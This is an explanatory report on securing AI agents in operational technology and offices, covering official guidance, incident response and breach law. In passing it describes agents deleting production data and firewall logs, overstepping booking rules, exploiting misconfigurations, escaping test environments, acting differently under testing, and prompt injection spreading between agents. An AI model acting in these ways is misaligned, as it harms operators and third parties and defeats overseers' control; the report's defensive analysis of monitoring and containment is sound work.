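The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agents and turned off the optional permission checks that many users keep on, so these figures are not rates for ordinary use. The two products also differ in other ways, so asking first may not explain the whole gap. When a person rechecked 50 sampled runs, about a quarter of those the software had flagged were acceptable, and these acceptable runs all came from one type of scenario.

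Newer designs try to set an agent's limits before it starts work. CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String*, derives permissions from the user's request and stores them outside the text the model reads. It checks every tool call against these permissions and can give a helper agent fewer permissions than the main agent. Nothing the agent reads later can widen its permissions, which also limits the damage from prompt injection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent asked to fix a failing test not get write access to the software release system, and that it obtain a short-lived credential for each operation instead of storing a permanent one. The paper cautions that nobody has tested how well such designs work in real code repositories, where documentation often contains genuine commands.

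The most dependable limits on an agent are those enforced by the service it acts on, because that service receives every request. Railway could have refused or delayed the deletion whichever program sent it. A check in the code editor covers only the actions the editor can recognise, and an agent that can run general commands may reach an outside service in a way the editor's rules don't cover.

Enforced limits can't prevent every mistake, because some jobs include destructive actions. An agent that clears expired reservations needs permission to delete reservations, and it may delete the wrong ones. A correctly scoped token would allow that, so the company would need independent backups or a way to undo the deletion.

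## Agents in power, water and industrial control systems

In operational technology (OT), preventing a mistake matters much more than being able to undo it, because a physical process has no saved copy to restore. A company can recover a deleted booking from a backup, and a soft delete keeps a copy of the data in case anyone objects. If an open valve releases untreated sewage into a river, a water utility can close the valve but can't take the sewage back out.

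### How a plant differs from an office network

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, explains why office security practices don't transfer easily to plants. A cyber incident in an office usually leads to lost data or service, but in a plant it can injure people, wreck equipment, pollute the surroundings or cut off a town's water. Engineers therefore put safety and continuous operation ahead of secrecy, and accept some practices that an office security team would reject. For example, operators may share one powerful account so that looking for a password doesn't delay their response to an overflowing tank.

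Industrial control equipment lasts for decades, and some of it no longer gets security fixes. Installing a fix may require stopping the process, so operators usually wait for scheduled maintenance. An ordinary network scan can knock some old devices offline. An agent that explored such a network by querying every device it found could stop a machine without trying to change any of its settings.

Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so many controllers will carry out a correctly formed command from any computer that can reach them. Unlike a cloud service such as Railway, an old controller cannot check who sent a command or whether the sender is allowed to give it. The operator has to put those checks in the network around the device.

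Logs and backups are often poor as well. Many devices record little, and some can't make a complete backup of their own settings.

Plants have the advantage of changing slowly. The same devices exchange the same kinds of messages for years, so unusual traffic is easier to spot than on an office network. Plant engineers have also long divided networks into separate zones so that a fault in one is less likely to spread.

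### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe these zones with the Purdue model, which sorts a site's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. In a water treatment works, a chlorine sensor and a dosing pump are at level 0. A controller at level 1 reads the sensor and adjusts the pump. At level 2, an operator watches the reading on a screen and can change the target. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. The company's email, accounts and planning software are at levels 4 and 5.

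In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries used the model to show where AI fits into a plant. The table below summarises the uses listed in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show what plants have actually installed.

| Level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
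|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one machine or line | Lightweight predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the systems behind them | Early warning of equipment trouble |
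| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Agents and language models that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together, including for signs of attack |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to estimate something specific, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models and agents typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. This keeps the least predictable software furthest from the machinery. A model that estimates from vibration whether a bearing will fail can be wrong, but it takes no text as input, so nobody can manipulate it through a maintenance note, and it has no tools for taking other actions.

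The nine agencies define "agent" broadly enough to include decision-making software that contains no language model. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that a plant uses "agentic AI" whether a language model is choosing the actions.

### How an agent in the office can affect the plant

Suppose the water company runs an agent at level 4 that has access to exported sensor readings, maintenance notes and the software that schedules repairs. The agent could affect the treatment works even though it can't send a command to a pump.

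An AI agent could give operators bad advice. If it wrongly reports that chlorine is too high and an operator lowers the dose, the effect on the water is the same as if the agent had adjusted the pump itself. The model might have made up the figure, or a prompt injection in a contractor's note might have caused the error. The best check is information that doesn't come from the agent. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to compare AI output with other sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

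An agent that can edit the repair schedule could postpone a pump's inspection. A firewall between the office and the plant couldn't block the change, because people carry out the schedule and no message would cross into the plant's network. The change might go unnoticed until the pump fails.

In the agencies' worked example, a fictional company wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, aiming to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies list only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure is at least as serious, because the generator could stop while people depend on it.

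A more direct danger is a link that was built for reading but can also carry commands. The agencies advise against giving AI systems persistent access into the OT network, because an attacker could use the same path. Credentials that work on both the office and plant networks create a similar path. A plant password left in an office folder would pose a similar risk to the stray token in the PocketOS case.

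New equipment can introduce a new internet connection, because some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need one to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without a continuous connection, and to insist that the operator can switch off its AI features.

The data exported for the agent could also help an attacker. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic stay useful for years, and the agencies warn that collecting operational data in one place makes it easier to plan precise physical damage. If the water company put this data behind an open connector like those UpGuard found, a stranger could study the treatment works without accessing the company's network.

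### The nine agencies' principles

The December 2025 document is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Its scope includes all machine learning in OT, whereas guidance devoted to agents came only in May 2026. It sets out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn how it can fail, settle who is responsible for each part of it, and train staff to question its output.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Check first whether an established technology would do the job. Then protect the plant's data and find out what AI the vendors have built in.
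3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Test the system on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then in production.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafes.** Keep people involved in critical decisions, and make sure the plant can run without the AI.

The NSA (2025) was blunter when announcing the document, advising operators to integrate AI only when it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks.

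#### Drift, false alarms and lost skill

Many of the risks in the document would exist even if nobody attacked the plant. One is model drift, where a model becomes less accurate because conditions have moved away from those in its training data, for instance after a plant changes its production process. Nothing visibly breaks, so the agencies recommend setting safe operating limits in advance and watching for results outside them.

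Because real faults are rare, even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks each of a company's 500 pumps every day, or 182,500 checks a year. If 20 of those checks coincide with a real fault and the model catches 95% of them, operators get 19 useful alarms. If the model also wrongly flags 1% of checks on healthy pumps, operators get about 1,825 false alarms, or five a day, and only about 1% of all alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of checks on healthy pumps.

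The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. False alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes.

When a model goes wrong, it may be hard to find out why, which slows repairs and complicates audits. The agencies encourage operators to explore tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is still unclear whether these tools are good enough for OT. Asking a language-model agent for its reasons is no substitute, because its answer may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's "confession".

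Operators who rely on AI may also forget how to run the plant without it. That would undermine two of the document's main safeguards, human approval and a return to manual control. An operator who hasn't run the process by hand for five years will be worse at spotting a bad recommendation and at taking over. Regular practice would help, though it takes time away from normal work.

#### Language models and safety decisions

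In the document, "safety" always means physical safety, not information security. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

That still leaves plenty of work for a language model, such as summarising a shift log or drafting a maintenance plan. But it can be hard to tell which decisions involve safety. Postponing an inspection may be a safety decision even though it looks like an administrative change in the scheduling software.

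The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of OT unless a person is in the loop. If a system only gives advice, they suggest sending that advice through the plant's existing change-approval process. They urge more caution with a system that changes settings itself, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. Such a system should have thresholds at which a person has to step in.

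Some processes need a response within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for human approval. A language model is a poor choice for them, since the agencies note that AI may be too slow for OT's strict timing requirements. Conventional controllers already handle these processes well.

#### Failsafes and one-way data

Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before a process switches back, and to include instructions for bypassing the AI in their emergency plans.

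They also prefer that the plant send its data to a separate system for the AI to read, so the AI needs no standing connection into the plant. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer through a staging area that keeps an audit record.

A data diode is a hardware device that carries data in only one direction, so even a completely misled agent can't send a command back through it. It is one of the few protections that don't depend on how the model behaves.

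A drawback of one-way transfer is that the agent can't request readings left out of the export. It also doesn't protect against bad advice, altered repair schedules or the theft of exported data.

### Zero trust in a plant

CISA's April 2026 guide doesn't discuss AI, and the "agents" in it are monitoring programs installed on computers. Most of its advice still applies to AI agents, because a plant has to check an agent's requests as it would any other user's. Under zero trust, a system checks the requester's identity and the circumstances of a request even when it comes from inside the network. The system's designers assume that an intruder may already be inside.

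The guide's most useful idea for AI agents is to set separate read and write permissions for individual data points. A controller might hold a current temperature, a target temperature and an on/off setting. An agent that monitors the process could have permission only to read the current temperature. This is similar to issuing a token that can manage web domains but can't delete storage. Many older controllers can't enforce such permissions themselves, so a separate system between the agent and the controller has to enforce them.

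CISA also points out that operators often intend remote access to be read-only but can't enforce this without a system for managing privileged accounts. A utility that calls its agent read-only should therefore be able to name the component that would block a write.

The guide strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only entry point for remote access. A jump host adds a login to an old network that has none, and some versions can record each session and limit its length. For changes to the logic of critical systems, CISA recommends a second proof of identity, which in many plants is physical access to the equipment. In those plants, an agent couldn't make such changes without a person.

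The office and plant should also have separate systems for managing identities, so that neither an agent nor someone who steals its office login can use that login in the plant.

The guide accepts that operators in some plants share an account, but the December principles call for logs that distinguish the AI from every person and ordinary machine. An agent therefore needs its own account even where people share one. If it used the operators' account, investigators couldn't tell whether the agent or an operator had changed a setting.

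The guide's procedure for making changes may be its hardest advice to reconcile with using an agent. Specialists review each proposed change for technical soundness and effects on safety, operations and maintenance. A manager then authorizes it, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. An agent could propose dozens of changes in the time one review takes. The reviewers should set the pace, even if this gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

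### What utilities have deployed

Public descriptions of AI at utilities seldom give enough detail to tell exactly what the software can do. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* describes several uses in New York. Outside the power sector, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) describes SMART, an AI tool that gives recommendations to US air traffic controllers. The last column of the table is an inference from these descriptions.

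| Organisation | Reported use | Can it read, recommend or act? |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Edison | Customer service, inspections, mapping, early signs of equipment trouble | Reads and probably recommends; no control of equipment reported |
| National Grid | Helping to free up grid capacity for large customers | Probably recommends |
| New York Power Authority | Analysing drone data to manage vegetation near its equipment | Reads |
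| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Recommendations for managing air traffic | Recommends; not connected to the main control systems |

None of these is a documented case of a language-model agent operating plant equipment. Consolidated Edison's customer service system may well use a language model, but it answers questions about bills rather than operating circuit breakers.

The US Department of Energy is funding more ambitious AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The tools may not be in use yet, and "manage" could mean either advising an operator or acting independently.

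Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable results are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. That is a judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, most utilities could not properly investigate an incident involving an agent.

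Better evidence may come from New York's utility regulator. On 17 September 2026 it gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies. The request suggests that the regulator didn't have this information either.

The lists may not show how common agents are, because the order defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A demand-forecasting model and an agent that controls a pump would both count, and readers could tell the two apart only if utilities say what each system can change.

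### Lee's case that adoption outpaces monitoring

Robert M. Lee, who runs the OT security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a process and adjusts it. He says some early adopters are exploring agentic AI at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining, but he doesn't name them or say how much their systems can do without a person.

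According to Lee, pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI shortens testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. Many plants already can't work out what happened after an incident because they have little monitoring of their operational technology. Adding software that makes its own decisions will make incidents harder to investigate.

Lee also argues that attackers are getting better at causing physical disruption. One group, KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure. Another, ELECTRUM, attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In December 2025 it attacked distributed energy systems in Poland, including the software that manages renewable generation. Companies now want AI to optimise this kind of infrastructure.

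Lee asks organisations to prepare for two failures. In the first, a fall in the AI market puts a vendor out of business and its product disappears overnight, so the plant has to run without it. This failure is easy to overlook because it can happen without an attacker or a faulty model. In the second, an incident occurs and nobody has recorded enough data to tell whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake.

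Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it would benefit commercially from Lee's main recommendation. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring probably explains some of the difference, but companies that pay for it are also likely to have larger security teams and better emergency plans.

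The claim that plants lack monitoring is well supported, since CISA's zero-trust guide also describes OT logging as often minimal. The claim about the speed of adoption is plausible but much harder to check, because Lee gives no figures for how many plants use AI in the control loop. Human groups carried out the attacks Lee describes, and Lee attributes none of them to a plant's own AI.

Neither Lee nor the nine agencies cite a confirmed case of a connected AI agent physically disrupting a plant. Lee would have had good reason to mention one, so there probably isn't a well-known case. But if many plants can't investigate their own incidents, an agent could have contributed to one without anyone knowing.

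### The outages of November 2026

People can also easily blame AI for a failure it didn't cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, among others. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix and said the outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

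The FAA's failure had the most serious physical consequences. On 13 November, the FAA stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. It had expanded SMART to all 22 of its en route regions three days earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), which relies on a report in Scientific American. The timing was bound to make people suspect the AI.

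The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, ruled SMART out the same evening. Ryan reports that Duffy said it gives recommendations and isn't connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft. This argument is useful because investigators can check what a program is connected to. But it didn't quite rule SMART out, because the fault was in the telecommunications network that carries radio and radar data.

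Stronger evidence came on 30 November, when L3Harris, the FAA's main telecommunications contractor, found that two incompatible types of router had flooded the network with messages. An upgrade of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. According to CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026), the FAA had earlier reported about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the disruption affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct en route traffic. L3Harris has an interest in how people explain the failure, and the FAA had not yet confirmed the finding, but it is specific enough for others to test.

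On the evening of the failure, Duffy said that older equipment had failed while newly installed digital equipment kept working. L3Harris's explanation changes that first official account by putting part of the blame on an upgrade. Early accounts of complicated failures are often incomplete, whether they clear AI or blame it.

AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage, if the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is right. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install fixes. Clayton said this patching had stopped some of the NSA's systems from coming back up. The NSA had said only that the network went offline during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's explanation. Testing the patches first might have prevented the outage, but narrower permissions for AI agents would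 not have, because no agent was reported to have touched the network.

If AI finds flaws faster than plants can schedule shutdowns to patch them, more equipment will run with flaws that attackers know about. CISA recommends isolating equipment that can't be patched promptly, restricting what can communicate with it and monitoring it more closely.

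## What official guidance and law require

Two official documents from 2026 deal directly with AI agents, but neither creates a legal duty. The binding rules are mostly older laws on personal data, health records and electricity. Few of them mention AI, but many apply when an agent leaks records or disrupts a service, just as they would if an employee or an ordinary program had done it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published broader guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. All six belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security arrangements instead of creating a separate discipline. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping it may be safer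 than giving it to an agent.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and give an invented example of each.

Privilege risks come from what an agent has permission to do. In one example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments through it, while the logs look normal. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them.

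Design and configuration risks exist before an agent starts work. For example, a company's ticket-sorting agent might rely on an outside scheduling component whose permissions nobody has reviewed properly. If the system checks permissions only at start-up and reuses the result, the agent can still call sensitive account functions after an attacker takes over the component. Weak separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

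The example of behaviour risk is the patching agent that deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to. Behaviour risk also includes agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. On 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked this risk to a real case, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

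Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. In the agencies' example, agents that plan, look things up and carry out tasks keep handing unclear work to one another until the system runs short of resources. Parts of it fail, one agent makes up an answer, and others accept it as true. An agent then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions spread to another agent and expose confidential data. The agencies cite no real incident that unfolded this way.

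Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. For example, several agents may jointly approve a mistaken payment. Because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which part caused the error or who should answer for it.

These categories overlap. The procurement, ticket and patching examples all depend on an agent having more access than it needed, and the PocketOS deletion would fit under both privilege and behaviour. The categories are therefore more useful as a planning checklist than for counting incidents.

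### What the agencies want operators to do

The agencies list more than 100 practices, which is a lot for a company without a security team. A small company could reasonably start with the short appendix on what should be in place before any agent is deployed, including strong authentication, least privilege, expiring credentials and a tested incident response plan.

Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys instead of using a developer's login, so that staff can cut off the agent without locking out the people who work with it. The organisation should keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

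An agent's permissions should be narrow, and the system should check them at every request. That check would have stopped the attacker in the ticket example. High-impact actions should require a credential issued for that specific action, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

**Human approval.** The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Operators should decide which actions need approval by assessing each one's likely impact, its probability and whether anyone can reverse it. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which would have saved the firewall logs.

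An agent should be deployed in stages, starting with little access and independence, gaining more as its operators learn how it behaves, and losing some after failures. A retailer might let an agent read orders, then draft refunds, and later issue small ones.

A clean record at one stage is limited evidence about the next, because an agent that can only read has had no chance to delete anything. Rare failures also take a long time to show up. If an agent handles 1,000 requests without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 10,000 requests a month, that rate would produce about 30 serious errors.

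The agencies want operators to log prompts, tool calls, and the agent's memory use, decisions and actions, along with every change to its identity or permissions. They want these logs kept where the agent cannot access them. They admit that the logs are huge and repetitive, and that a tool may act outside the area the operator monitors.

An organisation can therefore record almost everything and still not find what it needs. CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when they are attacked, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026). A company could test this by giving an analyst one altered record and timing how long it takes to find which agent changed it, at whose request, and what the agent had read beforehand. The logs also need protection because they will contain copies of any sensitive material the agent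 read.

Some of the other recommended practices have weaker support. The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check each other's output. These checks may catch random mistakes, but hostile text that works on one agent may well work on another, as often happened in the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran. A second agent is therefore a reasonable extra check but a poor substitute for narrow permissions.

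### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also say never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition of the same guidance last modified in September, keeps both points.

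This is awkward because the guidance opens by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". CISA's announcement (2026) likewise described agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". Neither text names an operator, gives a number or describes what the agents do. The agencies also don't say whether organisations that already have such agents should switch them off.

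#### The case that the advice is too strict

A rule may not change behavior if much of its audience is already breaking it. Some readers may conclude that the agencies are out of touch and ignore the rest of the guidance, including the parts that would help them most.

The rule also excludes much ordinary work. An agent that answers customers has to read their names and orders, and an email assistant reads every message that arrives. If "non-sensitive" excludes personal data, few office agents qualify. The agencies don't define "low-risk", so a determined manager can apply the label to almost anything.

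The agencies seem to expect organisations to go beyond the low-risk rule. They recommend approval by several agents for "moderate stakes actions", and by several agents and a person for "high stakes actions", but an organisation that followed the rule would seldom need either. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave much softer advice in a separate publication in July, telling organisations to "balance innovation with security".

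Security teams also object that attackers use AI to act at software speed, while a team that isn't allowed to give agents sensitive work can't use them to inspect its own critical systems, where a fast response matters most.

#### The case that it is right for now

The best argument for the rule is the guidance's conclusion that gaps in testing make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". The agencies write that current evaluation methods can give different results after small changes in wording, vary from one scenario to another, and only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently when they are being tested.

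An operator that can't measure how often an agent will fail can't show that the risk is acceptable. It can still limit the damage a failure would do, most simply by keeping the agent on low-risk tasks. The agencies present the advice as temporary. Until practices, evaluations and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Operators who already use agents in critical infrastructure have accepted the risk, perhaps without measuring it. Their use of agents doesn't show that the risk is small, so it isn't a reason to reject a blunt rule. Such a rule also suits an organisation where nobody can judge a more complicated one.

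The advice is right for agents that can change critical systems, but too strict for sensitive data if operators take it literally. An agent that can open one customer's record at a time, through an account that permits nothing else, puts far less at risk than one that can query the whole table. The agencies' tests of impact, likelihood and reversibility would separate these two cases much better than the word "sensitive" does. But a leak can't be reversed, so the database has to enforce the limit on how much the agent can read.

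### Ten practices for incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which advises on what to do when an agent misbehaves. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's preferred term for AI, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), so an "SI agent" is an AI agent. Johnson reports that the advice followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, including Hugging Face.

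The ten voluntary practices follow the usual stages of incident management:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity |
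| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for companies that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though NIST, NSA and CISA say they "may also apply to deployers". An ordinary company can easily adopt some of the preparation, such as restricting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations, building a way to stop the agent quickly, and holding drills. It should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, so it can't assume that a forgotten token will go unnoticed.

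Other practices suit a laboratory better. For example, few companies need to worry about an agent copying its own model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because most use a model that runs on someone else's computers.

Johnson notes that the agencies also advise against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress earlier in October that leading companies did almost exactly that, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies also want companies to work with independent outside auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

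#### What counts as an incident

The agencies want organisations to define and score control incidents and near-misses in advance. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

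The definition covers more than computer security. The agencies give unauthorised payments and unauthorised movement of physical equipment as possible examples, so an agent that opened a valve without permission would qualify.

An agent obeying a prompt injection would not count as a control incident, because the agencies treat the attacker's text as an instruction. By this definition, the PocketOS deletion was probably a control incident and the Supabase ticket demonstration would not have been. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model misbehaves without provocation. It is less useful to a company that has lost customer records, because staff often won't know the cause until they have investigated. A company's own plan should therefore cover both kinds of incident.

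### One response, step by step

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to merge duplicate patient records, and one morning a nurse notices that some patients' allergy lists have disappeared.

1. Staff revoke the agent's credentials at every service that accepts them. Closing the chat window isn't enough, because the agent may have started helper agents or scheduled jobs. If a service remembers earlier approvals, as in the agencies' ticket example, staff also have to end the agent's open sessions. Meanwhile, doctors ask patients about allergies directly.

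2. They preserve the logs from the database, the connector and the login system, together with the agent's conversation and everything its tools returned. The copies go somewhere the agent has never had access to. This has to happen early because many systems overwrite old logs.

3. They find out what the agent changed. The database's own log is a better starting point than the agent's summary. Staff list every record altered under the agent's identity and compare each with a backup. They also check what it read or sent elsewhere, and look for new accounts or scheduled jobs that could restart the problem.

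4. They restore the missing data. Putting back the whole of last night's database would erase this morning's genuine entries, so they restore only the affected fields, and a clinician checks them. The agent stays off until someone has narrowed its permissions and tested the new limits.

5. They report the incident to patients, regulators and the agent's supplier, as the law and their contracts require. Some legal deadlines start when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, so this work begins well before the other steps are finished.

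The October practices list preserving evidence before shutdown, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) summarises them in that order. In practice the steps overlap, and stopping an agent that is still deleting allergy lists should come first. Revoking a credential destroys very little evidence, but restarting or wiping the machine could erase what was in the machine's memory.

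The third step is usually the hardest, and it depends on decisions the clinic made months earlier. If the agent used a doctor's login, staff can't easily separate its changes from the doctor's. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that an organisation that can't establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more systems than necessary. A clinic could lose access to all its patient records for a day.

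Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have a well-tested plan for ordinary cyber incidents but not many have updated it for AI. This is the impression of a lawyer who works in the area, not a survey finding. Official guidance is also unfinished. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating its standard incident guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

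### People harmed by someone else's agent

In December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

Under the practices, companies should set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, and should coordinate with them afterwards. But the practices are voluntary and written for the organisation running the agent. If someone else's agent breaks into a company's server, that company can't insist on seeing the logs and may not even know that an agent was responsible.

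Smaller harms are even easier to miss. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no relationship with the person whose assistant removed them or with the company that made the assistant. The gym could put the customer back if it noticed, but the October practices offer it little help.

Other laws may give a victim some rights. People who suffer damage from a violation of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can claim compensation. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, doesn't let patients sue for a violation, although some state laws may. Someone who loses money or a booking without a breach of privacy would usually have to rely on contract or negligence law, and negligence is hard to prove when the operator holds all the logs.

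### Duties already in force

The laws below bind an organisation because of the data it holds or the service it provides, and none of them was written for AI agents.

#### Personal data and health records

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads, even accidentally, to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. An agent that wipes a customer table can therefore cause a reportable breach even if nobody outside the company sees the records.

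The organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. A supplier that only processes the data must promptly tell its client about the breach.

HIPAA covers most US healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. They must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, they must also notify the US health department within the same period.

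HIPAA's breach rule concerns improper access, use and disclosure, so it would not usually apply if an agent only deleted records. The law's security rule still requires backups, access controls and activity logs.

HIPAA also presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor is whether anyone actually obtained or viewed it. A clinic that left a connector open may be able to show from complete logs that no stranger ran a query, but if it can see only the last 100 queries, it probably can't, and may have to notify everyone in the database.

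#### The electricity grid and other essential services

In North America, operators of large power stations and high-voltage lines must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. In the United States, the federal energy regulator approves these standards, and violations can lead to fines. The standards cover who has access to important control systems, how remote users connect, how staff manage changes and how operators respond to incidents. They do not apply to most local distribution networks.

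Many of these controls would apply to an agent with access to a covered system, but some definitions fit agents poorly. For example, the standards have long defined interactive remote access as access that a person starts, and excluded communication between systems. An agent that an engineer starts and then leaves to work alone has features of both.

The reporting rule has a similar gap. Operators must report the most serious incidents within an hour of identifying them, but the standards define a cyber security incident as a "malicious act or suspicious event". An agent's accidental error might look suspicious at first but turn out to be neither malicious nor suspicious. Separate rules on power failures may still require a report if customers lose electricity.

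The EU's NIS2 directive defines an incident as any event that compromises data or services, whatever the cause. It covers many medium-sized and large organisations in energy, water, health, transport and digital services. These organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive takes effect through national laws, which several countries passed late.

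#### Federal agencies and defence contractors

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires US federal civilian agencies to notify CISA of incidents. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* say this includes incidents involving control systems or contractor-run systems. The law's definition of an incident covers violations of security policy as well as attacks, so an agent exceeding its permissions could count as one.

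Defence contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. They also have a legal duty to keep images of the affected systems and other relevant data for 90 days, according to DC3, the US defence department's cyber crime centre.

### Adopted but not yet applicable

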